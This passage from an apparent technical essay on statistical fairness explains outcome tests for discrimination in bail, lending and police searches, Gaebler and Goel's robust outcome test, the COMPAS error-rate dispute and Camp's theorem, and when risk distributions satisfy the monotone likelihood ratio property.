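Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018), in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, estimated the outcomes of marginal cases. Courts in Miami and Philadelphia assign defendants to bail judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose that a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and police rearrest 12 of them, while a lenient judge releases 70 and police rearrest 15. The ten additional releases led to three more rearrests, so the rearrest rate at the margin is about 30 percent. Using this approach, Arnold and colleagues estimated that the rearrest rate was 22 to 23 percentage points higher for marginal white defendants than for marginal Black defendants, which suggests that judges held Black defendants to a stricter standard. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the random assignment of judges in New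 York City to estimate each group's average risk of misconduct, and attributed two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates to the disparate impact of judges' decisions. The economists Anwar and Fang compared officers of different races, which can show only whether some officers are more biased than others.

When detailed records exist, researchers can use the risk-adjusted regression of Jung and colleagues. They estimate each person's risk from everything on record, compare decision rates among people with similar estimated risks, and calculate how much an unrecorded factor could change the result. In 2.2 million police stops in New York, the estimated racial disparities in searches were much larger with this method than with a regression that controlled for every recorded variable.

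### The theorem and its proof

Gaebler and Goel's robust outcome test uses only the decision rate and the success rate of each group. It indicates discrimination against a group if that group has both a lower decision rate and a higher success rate than the other group. Otherwise the test is inconclusive. It does not adjust the decision rates for income or any other variable, which avoids both omitted-variable and included-variable bias.

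The theorem concerns two groups, 0 and 1, whose risk distributions satisfy the MLRP. The decision maker selects everyone in group 0 with a risk of at least t₀ and everyone in group 1 with a risk of at least t₁. If group 1 has a lower but nonzero decision rate and a higher success rate than group 0, then t₁ is higher than t₀.

To prove this, suppose group 1 does not face a higher threshold, so t₁ ≤ t₀. It is enough to show that group 1 then can't have both a lower decision rate and a higher success rate. The MLRP implies that one group's risks dominate the other's, so there are two cases.

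If group 1 has the higher risks, then

Pr(R ≥ t₁ | group 1) ≥ Pr(R ≥ t₀ | group 1) ≥ Pr(R ≥ t₀ | group 0).

The left inequality holds because lowering a threshold can only add people, and the right one follows from dominance. So group 1's decision rate is at least as high as group 0's, and the benchmark test does not indicate discrimination against group 1.

If group 0 has the higher risks, we compare success rates, which equal the mean risk of the people selected:

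E(R | R ≥ t₀, group 0) ≥ E(R | R ≥ t₀, group 1) ≥ E(R | R ≥ t₁, group 1).

The left inequality holds because the MLRP preserves dominance among people above any cutoff. The right inequality holds because lowering the threshold from t₀ to t₁ only adds people with risks below t₀, which lowers the mean. So group 1's success rate is no higher than group 0's, and the standard outcome test does not indicate discrimination against group 1.

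Dominance alone is enough when group 1 has the higher risks. When group 0 has the higher risks, the proof also requires that its risks remain higher among people above a cutoff. The hazard rate order, which is weaker than the monotone likelihood ratio property, also guarantees this, so the theorem would hold under the hazard rate order for decision makers who use strict thresholds.

### What the test concludes for the example groups

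The table applies the test to the groups from earlier sections.

| Groups and thresholds | Decision rates | Success rates | Robust outcome test | Is this right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0.5, B at 0.5 | 0.50, 0.80 | 0.62, 0.69 | Inconclusive | Yes |
| A at 0.5, B at 0.2 | 0.50, 1.00 | 0.62, 0.59 | Discrimination against A | Yes |
| A at 0.5, B at 0.8 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.62, 0.80 | Inconclusive | No, it misses discrimination against B |
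| C at 0.5, D at 0.5 | 0.60, 0.70 | 0.70, 0.63 | Discrimination against C | No, the threshold is the same |
| E at 0.5, F at 0.5 | 0.60, 0.70 | 0.65, 0.63 | Discrimination against E | No, the threshold is the same |

A and B satisfy the MLRP, so the test never gives a false alarm for them, but it can miss real discrimination. When the bank requires 0.8 from B and 0.5 from A, its decision rates are equal, because B has enough good applicants to make up for the higher threshold. In general, the test can detect discrimination against the group with higher risks only if it is severe enough to push that group's decision rate below the other group's, and discrimination against the group with lower risks only if it pushes that group's success rate above the other group's. Both conditions are harder to meet when the base rates are far apart, and Gaebler and Goel's simulations confirm that the test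 is then inconclusive more often.

The test fails for C and D, which don't satisfy the MLRP because the bank can judge C's applicants more accurately. Gaebler and Goel illustrate the same failure with continuous risks. The bank applies a 50 percent threshold to both groups and lends to 38 percent of the group that is easier to judge, of whom 67 percent repay, and to 50 percent of the other group, of whom 62 percent repay.

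It also fails for E and F, although F dominates E, so stochastic dominance cannot replace the MLRP in the theorem.

The auditor also has to allow for chance. Gaebler and Goel suggest testing the two gaps separately and using the larger p-value. Suppose the bank requires 0.5 from A and lends to everyone in B, as in the second row of the table, and each group has 1,000 applicants. The gap in decision rates is very large, but the success rates are only three points apart, so the p-value is about 0.13. With 10,000 applicants in each group, it would be below 0.001. A significant result indicates the direction of discrimination but doesn't measure how far apart the thresholds are.

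### When the two tests disagree

If the auditor knew which group had the higher risks, one test could be enough. Under the MLRP and equal thresholds, the group with higher risks has at least as high a decision rate and at least as high a success rate. So if the group with higher risks has a lower decision rate, it must face a higher threshold, and if the group with lower risks has a higher success rate, that group must face a higher threshold. But the auditor sees outcomes only for people the bank selected, so can't be sure which group had the higher risks. The robust outcome test avoids this problem by requiring that the same group have both a lower decision rate and a higher success rate.

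Gaebler and Goel describe the result as a guarantee that at least one of the two tests is correct, "though we do not know which one". This is true of any particular accusation, because if a bank does not discriminate against A, at least one test will not indicate that it does. But when the tests disagree, both can be wrong. If the bank applies the same threshold of 0.5 to A and B, it discriminates against neither, but the benchmark test indicates discrimination against A and the standard outcome test indicates discrimination against B.

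The four rates at the start of this section are compatible with any order of the thresholds. In each row of the next table, the bank lends to 50 percent of one group, and 62 percent of those borrowers repay. It lends to 80 percent of the other group, and 69 percent of those borrowers repay. The MLRP holds in every row.

| Shares at risks 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 in the group with the 50 percent decision rate | Its threshold | Shares at the same risks in the group with the 80 percent decision rate | Its threshold | Which test is right? |
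|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.20, 0, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.5 | Neither |
| 0.40, 0.10, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.20, 0.06, 0.22, 0.52 | 0.4 | Benchmark test |
| 0.50, 0.06, 0.22, 0.22 | 0.4 | 0.15, 0.05, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.5 | Standard outcome test |

### Why the signs reverse for police searches

Discrimination against a group means a higher threshold for loans, which people want, and a lower threshold for police searches, which they do not. The theorem identifies the group with the higher threshold, which for searches is the group that officers favour. So the robust outcome test indicates discrimination against a group if officers search it more often and find contraband in a smaller share of those searches. Gaebler and Goel use this form of the test for searches by California police.

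Simoiu and colleagues constructed two cases that have identical search and success rates but opposite kinds of discrimination. In both, police search 71 percent of red drivers and 64 percent of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39 and 44 percent of these searches. The robust outcome test would indicate discrimination against red drivers in both cases. The threshold for red drivers is 30 percent in both, so the test is right in the case where the threshold for blue drivers is 35 percent and wrong in the case where it is 25 percent.

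The MLRP explains the difference. Gaebler and Goel show that two beta distributions satisfy the property exactly when one has an α at least as large as the other's and a β at least as small. When the test is right, the parameters (α, β) are (10.2, 18.8) for red drivers and (10.3, 16.2) for blue drivers, which meet this condition. When it is wrong, they are (10.8, 19.8) and (2.1, 4.1), which do not. In that second case, the blue drivers' risks are much more spread out because officers can more easily tell which of them are guilty.

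Simoiu and colleagues argue that such cases are ordinary. For example, innocent people who expect discrimination may be as nervous as guilty people, which would make it harder to tell who in their group is guilty.

### Inconsistent decision makers and other goals

Real decision makers don't apply a strict threshold. Two loan officers may disagree about the same applicant, and one officer may decide differently on different days. Gaebler and Goel prove a more general theorem that replaces each group's threshold with a curve giving the share of applicants the bank accepts at each level of risk. The curve must never fall as risk rises. We can think of it as a threshold that varies at random. If the bank accepts 20 percent of applicants at risk 0.5, for example, its threshold is at or below 0.5 in 20 percent of cases.

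The general theorem requires the MLRP to hold both for the two groups' risks and for their varying thresholds. Under these conditions, if one group has a lower decision rate and a higher success rate, the bank accepts its members no more often than the other group's at any level of risk, and less often at some levels.

The condition on thresholds holds if, for example, the bank accepts a share 1/(1 + exp(λ(t − r))) of applicants at risk r, with the same λ for both groups. A larger λ means more consistent decisions. If λ is 10 and t is 0.5 for both A and B, the bank accepts 5, 50 and 95 percent of applicants at the three levels of risk. It lends to 36 percent of A and 64 percent of B, and 64 percent of the borrowers in A and 72 percent of those in B repay. The test is therefore inconclusive, as it should be when both groups face the same threshold.

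The condition can fail if the bank judges one group more consistently than another. Suppose two groups both have D's risk distribution. In the first, the bank lends to everyone with a risk of at least 0.5 and to nobody else. In the second, it accepts 50 percent of applicants at 0.2, 90 percent at 0.5 and everyone at 0.8. The first group has a lower decision rate (70 percent against 81) and a higher success rate (63 percent against 56), so the test indicates discrimination against it. But its applicants at 0.5 are more likely to get a loan than the second group's.

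The general theorem also covers goals other than a yes-or-no outcome. If a bank cares about profit, for example, its expected profit on each applicant replaces risk, and its average profit per loan replaces the success rate.

### When outcomes do not capture the decision maker's goals

Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2023) argue in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* that outcomes may not reveal bias even if researchers know the outcomes of marginal cases perfectly. A bail judge weighs the risk of misconduct against the benefits of release, such as letting the defendant keep a job. If these benefits vary, the judge will accept more risk from some defendants than from others. Marginal Black and white defendants may then have different rates of misconduct because they differ in employment, even though the judge ignores race. Canay and colleagues prove that this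 gap can be positive, negative or zero whether or not the judge is biased, even if the benefits of release are unrelated to race.

Their paper came out before Gaebler and Goel's and does not discuss the robust outcome test, but the objection applies to that test too. Suppose that a bank earns 1,000 dollars on a large loan if the borrower repays and loses 1,000 if not, so it breaks even at a risk of 0.5. On a small loan it earns 100 or loses 400, so it breaks even at 0.8. Two groups have the same risks as D, and so satisfy the MLRP, but one asks only for small loans and the other only for large ones. The bank lends to 30 percent of the group that wants small loans, of whom 80 percent repay, and to 70 percent of the group that wants large loans, of whom 63 percent repay. The test indicates discrimination against the group that wants small loans, although the bank makes every loan that does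 not lose money on average.

The extension to other goals helps if the auditor can observe profits. The small loans earn nothing on average and the large ones earn 257 dollars, so the group that wants small loans has a lower decision rate and a lower average profit, and the test is inconclusive. But the theorem does not guarantee this result, because it requires the MLRP to hold for expected profits. Here it does not, since expected profits range from −600 to 600 dollars in one group and from −300 to 0 in the other. Evidence that two groups' repayment risks satisfy the property therefore doesn't show that their profits do.

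An auditor who has only repayment records can still use the test to check whether the bank lends less often to one group than to equally risky applicants from the other. Here it does lend less often to the group that wants small loans. Gaebler and Goel's definition counts this as discrimination whatever the cause, as with the bank that unintentionally underestimates one group's risk. Canay and colleagues instead ask whether a decision maker treats people differently when they are alike in everything except race. A difference in thresholds for repayment risk is not enough to answer that question.

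Canay and colleagues show that comparing marginal outcomes detects bias if each judge's cutoff varies only with race, not with other characteristics the researcher can't see. Even then, a gap in those outcomes may reflect mistaken predictions, errors in the recorded outcomes or race-related differences in the costs of detention, as well as prejudice.

Errors in the recorded outcomes are still a problem under the general theorem. Gaebler and Goel acknowledge that their test needs unbiased outcomes, which they consider likely when the outcome is whether a police search finds contraband. Unbiased outcomes are harder to get when the goal is vague. *Bias at the Borderline* measures the quality of papers by five outcomes, including citations. It describes them all as proxies and notes that an institution's prestige may improve several of them.

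In response to Canay and colleagues, Arnold and colleagues changed the definition of bias used in their study of Miami and Philadelphia. Under the new definition, a judge is biased against Black defendants if the judge sees a greater benefit in releasing the marginal white defendant than the marginal Black defendant. This makes the test valid, since the benefit of releasing a marginal defendant equals that defendant's expected misconduct. But Canay and colleagues point out that the two marginal defendants may differ in many ways besides race, so a judge who ignores race when assessing the benefits of release could still count as biased.

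## A theorem about error rates of risk scores

An auditor who knows the outcomes of everyone with a score, not only those selected, can calculate the score's error rates. Camp proved that if a calibrated score's distributions in two groups satisfy the MLRP, differences between the groups' error rates follow from a difference in base rates. Critics often treat such differences in error rates as evidence that a score is biased.

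### How to count a score's mistakes

The auditor first chooses a cutoff and treats everyone at or above it as predicted to have the outcome. Statisticians call these people predicted positives, whether the outcome is good or bad. The table shows the results for 100 loan applicants from each of groups A and B when the outcome is repayment and the cutoff is 0.5.

| Measure | Definition | Group A | Group B |
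|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted positive rate | Share of the group at or above the cutoff | 50/100 = 0.50 | 80/100 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate | Share at or above the cutoff among people without the outcome | 19/59 = 0.32 | 25/41 = 0.61 |
| False negative rate | Share below the cutoff among people with the outcome | 10/41 = 0.24 | 4/59 = 0.07 |
| Positive predictive value | Share with the outcome among people at or above the cutoff | 31/50 = 0.62 | 55/80 = 0.69 |
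| Negative predictive value | Share without the outcome among people below the cutoff | 40/50 = 0.80 | 16/20 = 0.80 |

If the bank lends to all predicted positives, its decision rate is the predicted positive rate and its success rate is the positive predictive value. A false positive is then a loan to someone who defaults, and a false negative is a loan refused to someone who would have repaid. In criminal justice, where the outcome is usually a new arrest, a false positive is a defendant whom the score wrongly marks as likely to reoffend.

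### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 that the company Northpointe sold to US courts, rates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica reported that the score was biased against Black defendants. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares scores with new arrests over two years for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants in Broward County, Florida, and counts a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. The false positive rate was 45 percent for Black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants, and the false negative rates were 28 and 48 percent. Northpointe replied that the positive predictive values were similar, at 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows that when base rates differ, a score with equal positive predictive values can't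 have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. In ProPublica's data the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, proves a similar result about average scores. If a score is well-calibrated in both groups, and people with the outcome have the same average score in both, as do people without it, then either the base rates are equal or perfect prediction is possible.

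Chouldechova's result follows from an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction in a group with base rate p:

false positive rate = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × (1 − false negative rate),

where PPV is the positive predictive value. For group A this is 0.69 × 0.61 × 0.76 = 0.32. If two groups share a PPV but not a base rate, at least one of the other two rates has to differ, but the identity doesn't determine which one or in what direction. Two groups with base rates of 0.4 and 0.6 and a PPV of 0.65, for example, could both have a false positive rate of 0.30. Their false negative rates would then be 0.16 and 0.63.

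### What Camp proved

Camp assumes calibration instead of equal predictive values. Chouldechova notes that the two differ, and the scores of A and B are calibrated although their positive predictive values are 0.62 and 0.69. Camp's score need not be a probability and can run from 1 to 10, for example. It has to be "monotonically calibrated", meaning it is calibrated for both groups and the rate of the outcome rises with the score.

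Suppose such a score's distributions in two groups also satisfy the MLRP, and the groups have different base rates, which Camp calls outcome rates. Then at every cutoff with some people on each side, the group with the higher base rate has a higher predicted positive rate, a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. Its positive predictive value is at least as high as the other group's, and its negative predictive value is no higher. A and B fit this pattern at a cutoff of 0.5. Their negative predictive values are equal because only one level of risk lies below the cutoff.

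To see why, let c(x) be the rate of the outcome at score x, which is the same in both groups. Among members of B without the outcome, the density of scores is (1 − c(x))·b(x)/(1 − p_B), where p_B is B's base rate. The same formula holds for A. Dividing one by the other cancels 1 − c(x) and leaves

(b(x) / a(x)) × ((1 − p_A) / (1 − p_B)).

This is the original likelihood ratio times a constant, so it also rises with the score. Among defaulters, the ratios of B to A at the three levels of risk are 0.58, 1.44 and 3.60, or 1.44 times 0.4, 1 and 2.5. B's defaulters therefore dominate A's, so a larger share of them are above any cutoff. The same cancellation works for people who repay, with a different constant, so a smaller share of B's repayers are below any cutoff. B's base rate is also higher, because c(x) rises with the score and a larger share of B has high scores.

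Conversely, if the conditions hold and the false positive rates differ at even one cutoff, the base rates must differ, and so must the false positive and false negative rates at every other cutoff.

### How large the gaps must be

Camp also proves that at least one of the two gaps has a minimum size. At any cutoff, if B has the higher base rate, at least one of these statements is true:

- A's false negative rate divided by B's is at least p_B / p_A.
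- B's false positive rate divided by A's is at least (1 − p_A) / (1 − p_B).

The proof depends on whether the likelihood ratio has passed 1 at the cutoff. If it hasn't, every score below the cutoff is at least as common in A as in B. So the share of people who score below the cutoff and go on to have the outcome is also at least as large in A. Dividing these shares by the base rates gives the false negative rates, which proves the first statement. If the ratio has passed 1, every score above the cutoff is at least as common in B as in A, which gives the second statement. Both statements are true if the ratio is close to 1 at the cutoff.

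For A and B, both minimums are 0.59/0.41 = 1.44. At a cutoff of 0.5, A's false negative rate is 3.6 times B's and B's false positive rate is 1.9 times A's. For A and D (base rates 0.41 and 0.50) at a cutoff of 0.8, D's false positive rate is 1.77 times A's, above the minimum of 1.18, but A's false negative rate is 1.17 times D's, just below the minimum of 1.22.

Camp found that COMPAS scores approximately meet the theorem's conditions, and that the likelihood ratio is close to 1 at a score of 5. With base rates of 51 and 39 percent, the false negative rates should therefore differ by a factor of at least about 1.3 and the false positive rates by at least about 1.25. In ProPublica's data the factors are 1.7 and 1.9. These base rates may be too high, because *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its data. Correcting it lowers the overall rate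 of reoffending from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome and so depends little on how many reoffenders the data contain.

### Error rates without the property

Groups C and D have the same base rate, 0.50, and calibrated scores, but their risks don't satisfy the MLRP. If they did, equal base rates would mean identical risk distributions and equal error rates at every cutoff. The groups' error rates actually differ, and the direction of the gap depends on the cutoff.

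| Cutoff | False positive rate, C | False positive rate, D | False negative rate, C | False negative rate, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.52 |

An auditor using only the 0.5 cutoff would find more false positives in D, and one using only the 0.8 cutoff would find more in C. Kleinberg and colleagues' result allows this, because equal base rates make equal treatment of the two groups possible but don't guarantee it.

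Dominance isn't enough either. F dominates E and has the higher base rate (0.50 against 0.47), but at a cutoff of 0.8 F's false negative rate is 0.52 and E's is 0.49, the reverse of the order in Camp's theorem.

### What a gap in error rates says about bias

Gaebler and Goel's theorem needs the MLRP to hold for true risk, because it concerns thresholds on true risk. An auditor can see neither the thresholds nor the risks. Error rates depend only on people's scores and outcomes, so Camp's proof uses only the distribution of scores in each group and the rate of the outcome at each score. An analyst can check both in data, and the result holds even if the score is a poor estimate of true risk. But checking calibration requires outcomes for people on both sides of the cutoff. Researchers can follow defendants with low and high scores, whereas a bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused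 would have repaid.

When the conditions hold, the two groups' false positive rates differ if and only if their base rates differ. A gap in false positive rates therefore can't by itself show that the score is biased. If a score overstated one group's risk, people with the same score would have different outcome rates in the two groups, and the analyst could check for that directly.

A calibrated score can still be unfair. A lender that redlines, ignoring evidence of individual creditworthiness, can have a perfectly calibrated score. The recorded outcome may also be biased. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) object to explaining the COMPAS gaps by base rates because the data record arrests, and there are no reliable data on who commits crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the base rates differ for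 that reason, and a score can be calibrated to arrests while overstating the danger that Black defendants pose. Camp's theorem still applies to such a score, but only as a statement about arrests.

### Camp's warnings

Camp concludes that error rates are so sensitive to the distribution of risk that they measure unfairness poorly or not at all when groups' distributions differ. Camp does not want analysts to test for the MLRP before comparing error rates, or to use the bounds to decide how large a gap is acceptable. The theorem also does not remove the need to check how well a score works for each group and what harm it may do.

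In one of Camp's examples, police in a county arrest many more Black residents for minor offences. Suppose B is a group of 100 defendants and the outcome is a new arrest. Of these defendants, 41 are not rearrested, and a cutoff of 0.5 wrongly flags 25 of them. The police then bring in another 100 people from B on minor charges, each with a risk of 0.2. Of these, 80 are not rearrested, and the score flags none of them. The additional arrests lower B's false positive rate from 61 percent (25/41) to 21 percent (25/121), which is below A's 32 percent, so the score looks better for B even though the police have treated B worse.

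A bank's bias can also make a score look unfair to the group the bank favors. If a bank demands much more of Black applicants than of white ones, the Black borrowers it accepts will repay more often than the white ones. Camp points out that a repayment model tested on this bank's records would then have a higher false negative rate for white borrowers.

Software that checks models for fairness often reports ratios of these rates, sometimes with a recommended range of 80 to 125 percent. No cutoff with people on both sides could pass that test for A and B, since one of the two ratios is always at least 144 percent. Developers can make the rates similar by using a different cutoff for each group. In a simulation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), with base rates of 50 and 30 percent, a common cutoff of 0.50 gives false positive rates of 26.7 and 9.3 percent. Lowering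 the second group's cutoff to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9 percent and brings its false negative rate close to the first group's. For A and B, the bank could get similar error rates by requiring 0.5 from A and 0.8 from B, but it would then refuse B's applicants at 0.5 while lending to equally risky applicants from A. Camp illustrates the drawback with medical screening, where the group with less disease will have the higher false negative rate, and equalising the rates could mean screening too few people in the group with more disease.

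### The people whom the score wrongly flags

Many writers think that gaps in error rates matter even if they are unavoidable. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the concern that some people get higher scores although they "have done nothing to warrant" them. Chouldechova (2016), an earlier version of the paper on COMPAS, calculates how these gaps could affect sentences. Suppose everyone flagged as high risk gets the same added sentence. Black defendants who don't reoffend then get more extra time on average than white defendants who don't, and the difference is the added sentence times the gap in false positive rates. With an added sentence of a year and ProPublica's rates, that is about 2.6 months. Among defendants who do reoffend, the gap in false negative rates produces a difference of about 2.4 months. The gap in false positive rates persists among people charged with misdemeanours who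 have similar numbers of prior offences. Chouldechova concludes that balancing error rates is sometimes desirable, even if this makes scores less well calibrated.

According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, Chouldechova reinterpreted the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often for both groups. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged defendants who reoffended, stayed at 59 percent for white defendants and rose from 63 to 69 percent for Black defendants, as one would expect if flagging Black defendants now took stronger evidence.

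Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that complaints about false positive rates confuse a group's rate with an individual's risk of error. Under a calibrated score, a Black and a white defendant who both score 7 are equally likely to be wrongly flagged. One group's false positive rate is higher because more of its members have high scores. Long compares this to a teacher grading two sections of a class. The sections may have false positive rates of 40 and 15 percent because their base rates differ, which Long does not consider unfair to either section.

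Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that equal predictive values help a judge decide what to believe about a defendant, but that fairness is usually about how to act. Hellman looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which in ProPublica's data is 805 to 532 for Black defendants and 349 to 461 for white defendants. In Hellman's view, a difference in this ratio is a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the score compounds an earlier injustice, though it isn't unfair in itself. Camp's theorem weakens that suspicion, because a difference in base rates is enough to produce error gaps of this kind. Some suspicion remains, because the difference in base rates may itself result from injustice. Camp accepts this possibility but argues that deliberately miscalibrating the score is the wrong remedy.

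Hellman prefers a more accurate score as the remedy. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) proves that groups with lower average outcomes will have lower true and false positive rates unless decision makers select them disproportionately or predict their outcomes more accurately. It recommends collecting better data on those groups. By Camp's theorem, if a calibrated score had equal false positive rates in two groups with different base rates, its distributions in those groups could not satisfy the MLRP.

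## Mathematical conditions under which two groups' risks satisfy the property

The theorems about discrimination tests and error rates both assume that two groups' risks satisfy the MLRP. For simple models of risk, we can work out exactly when they do. This depends mainly on how far apart the groups' base rates are and how informative the evidence is about each group, but also on any earlier decisions about who gets into the pool.

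### Beta distributions

Researchers who want a smooth curve for a group's risks often use a beta distribution. Its density at risk p is proportional to p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α + β). The ratio of group 1's density to group 0's is therefore a constant times

p^a · (1 − p)^b, where a = α₁ − α₀ and b = β₁ − β₀.

The first factor rises with p if a is positive, and the second rises if b is negative. If a and b are both positive, the ratio is zero at p = 0 and p = 1, so it rises until p = a/(a + b) and then falls. If both are negative, it falls until that point and then rises. So the property holds unless a and b are both positive or both negative.

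Gaebler and Goel prove that two different beta distributions satisfy the property if and only if their density curves cross exactly once. Both curves enclose an area of 1, so they must cross. The ratio of the densities passes 1 once if it only rises, but must pass 1 twice if it is zero at both ends. An analyst who has fitted beta curves can therefore check the property by counting the crossings. This also works for normal and gamma distributions, but not for distributions in general. For example, the ratio of the group with shares of 0.1, 0.55 and 0.35 to D passes 1 only once, but the property fails.

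In general, a single crossing guarantees stochastic dominance but not the MLRP. For beta distributions, the two are equivalent. This is because if a and b have the same sign, one group has more people at both extremes of risk, so neither group can dominate.

If the two groups have the same total count, α + β, then a = −b and the property holds whatever their base rates. To see what the total count measures, code the outcome as 1 or 0. Its variance in a group with base rate μ is μ(1 − μ). The variance of the risks is the part of this that the available information explains, and for a beta distribution

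Var(R) / (μ(1 − μ)) = 1 / (α + β + 1).

Two groups have equal total counts when the information explains the same share of the variance in outcomes in both groups. We can calculate this share for any risk distribution. It is 23 percent for both A and B, 29 percent for C, and 22 percent for D.

In a draft from July 2024, Gaebler and Goel wrote that equal variance was sufficient. In the published paper, they corrected the condition to equal total count. Beta(2, 2) and Beta(0.08, 0.72) both have a variance of 0.05, but their means are 0.5 and 0.1, and the information explains 20 percent of the variance in outcomes in the first group and 56 percent in the second. The ratio of the first density to the second rises until a risk of 0.6 and then falls, so the property fails. If a bank applies a threshold of 0.5 to both groups, it lends to 50 percent of the first, of whom 69 percent repay, and to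 8 percent of the second, of whom 76 percent repay, so the robust outcome test would wrongly indicate discrimination against the second group.

The property can also hold when the total counts differ. If group 1 has the higher mean, the property holds as long as group 1's total count divided by group 0's lies between μ₀/μ₁ and (1 − μ₀)/(1 − μ₁). This range is 0.6 to 1.4 for base rates of 0.3 and 0.5, but only 0.9 to 1.1 for base rates of 0.45 and 0.5. With equal base rates, the ratio must be exactly 1. Groups with similar base rates must therefore be almost equally easy to judge, but this can differ more between groups whose base rates are far apart.

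Simoiu and colleagues constructed two cases of police searches that illustrate this. In the case where the robust outcome test is right, the total count for blue drivers is 0.914 times the count for red drivers, and the lower limit is 0.905, so the property only just holds. In the case where the test is wrong, the counts are 6.2 and 30.6, and the ratio of the two densities changes direction at a risk of 0.36, which is within the range of risks among searched drivers.

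### Normal distributions and the turning point

A risk r lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot follow a normal distribution, but its log-odds, log(r/(1 − r)), can. The risk is then called logit-normal. Log-odds rise with risk, so two groups' risks satisfy the MLRP exactly when their log-odds do.

The log of the ratio between two normal densities is a quadratic function. If the standard deviations are equal, the squared terms cancel and leave a straight line, so the property holds. Otherwise the ratio turns once, at

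x = (μ₀σ₁² − μ₁σ₀²) / (σ₁² − σ₀²).

The ratio of the narrower density to the wider one rises up to this point and then falls. The standard term for this pattern, given in *Coarse Information Design* (2023), is that the narrower distribution is "uniformly less variable" than the wider one.

Suppose the log-odds of repayment are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in group 0, and mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.2 in group 1. The ratio of group 1's density to group 0's falls until the log-odds reach −1.14, which is a risk of 0.24, and rises after that. The property therefore fails only in the lower tail, which contains 13 percent of group 0 and 9 percent of group 1.

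A failure there hardly affects the robust outcome test, because the theorem's proof compares the groups only above the bank's thresholds. At any threshold above a risk of 0.08 (log-odds of −2.5), group 1 still has a larger share of its applicants above the threshold and a higher average risk among them. The test can give a false alarm only if the bank's thresholds for both groups are below 0.08, and a bank with thresholds that low would reject fewer than one applicant in a hundred. Camp's theorem, however, covers every cutoff, so its conclusions can fail at extremely low ones.

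The result changes if the group with the wider spread has the lower average. If group 1's mean is −0.5 instead of 0.5, the ratio changes direction at +1.14, a risk of 0.76. With a common threshold of 0.8, the bank lends to 8.3 percent of group 0 and 5.8 percent of group 1. Of these borrowers, 85.7 percent in group 0 and 86.2 percent in group 1 repay. The test then indicates discrimination against group 1, although the auditor would need about 25,000 borrowers from each group for so small a gap in repayment to be statistically significant.

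Decision makers who select people with high risks, such as lenders and police officers, therefore have more reason to worry about the second arrangement, in which the group that is easier to judge has the lower base rate.

### Groups with the same base rate

Two groups with the same base rate satisfy the MLRP only if their risk distributions are identical. The property implies that one group has at least as large a share of its members above any given risk cutoff as the other does. The difference between their base rates equals the area between the curves that plot these shares against the cutoff. If the base rates are equal, the area is zero, so the curves coincide and the distributions are identical.

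When two groups have equal base rates, the property holds only if their risks have the same distribution. It therefore fails if the information is better for one group than for the other, because better information spreads risks out without changing their mean. It can fail even when the information explains the same share of the variance in both groups. Suppose half of one group has a risk of 0.2 and half a risk of 0.8, while 18 percent of another group has a risk of 0, 64 percent a risk of 0.5 and 18 percent a risk of 1. Both groups have a base rate of 0.5, and the information explains 36 percent of the variance in each, but the property fails because the distributions differ.

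Economists have studied this situation since 1972, when Edmund Phelps published a model of employers who cannot observe how productive a worker will be. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, restate it. An employer sees a test score that equals the worker's true productivity plus random noise, and estimates productivity as

(1 − γ) × (group average) + γ × (score),

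where γ is the variance of productivity divided by the variance of the score. Aigner and Cain call γ the reliability of the test. If productivity and noise are normal, the estimates are too, and their variance is γ times the variance of productivity. So γ is the share of variance that the test explains, and it plays the same role as the explained share in the beta model.

Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, distinguish two cases in Phelps's model. If the groups differ in average productivity but the test is equally informative about both, the estimates of productivity have equal spread, so they satisfy the MLRP. If the groups have the same distribution of productivity but the test is noisier for one, the property fails.

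Suppose γ is 0.8 for one group and 0.5 for another, and measure productivity in standard deviations from the common average. An employer who hires everyone with an estimate above −0.5 hires 71 percent of the group with the more reliable test and 76 percent of the other. Those hired have an average productivity of 0.43 in the first group and 0.29 in the second. The robust outcome test, with productivity as the outcome, would wrongly indicate discrimination against the first group. If the employer raises the cutoff to +0.5, it hires 29 percent of the first group and 24 percent of the second, and the test is inconclusive.

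Aigner and Cain describe an extreme version of the second situation, which they trace to the psychologist R. L. Thorndike. The test predicts productivity perfectly for white workers and not at all for Black workers, and the employer hires only workers whose estimates are above average. Half of the white workers get jobs and no Black workers do, although the two groups are equally productive and the employer applies the same cutoff to both. Fang and Moro describe a related result by Cornell and Welch, who assume that employers receive more signals about one group. As the number of candidates per job grows, the probability that this group fills every position approaches one.

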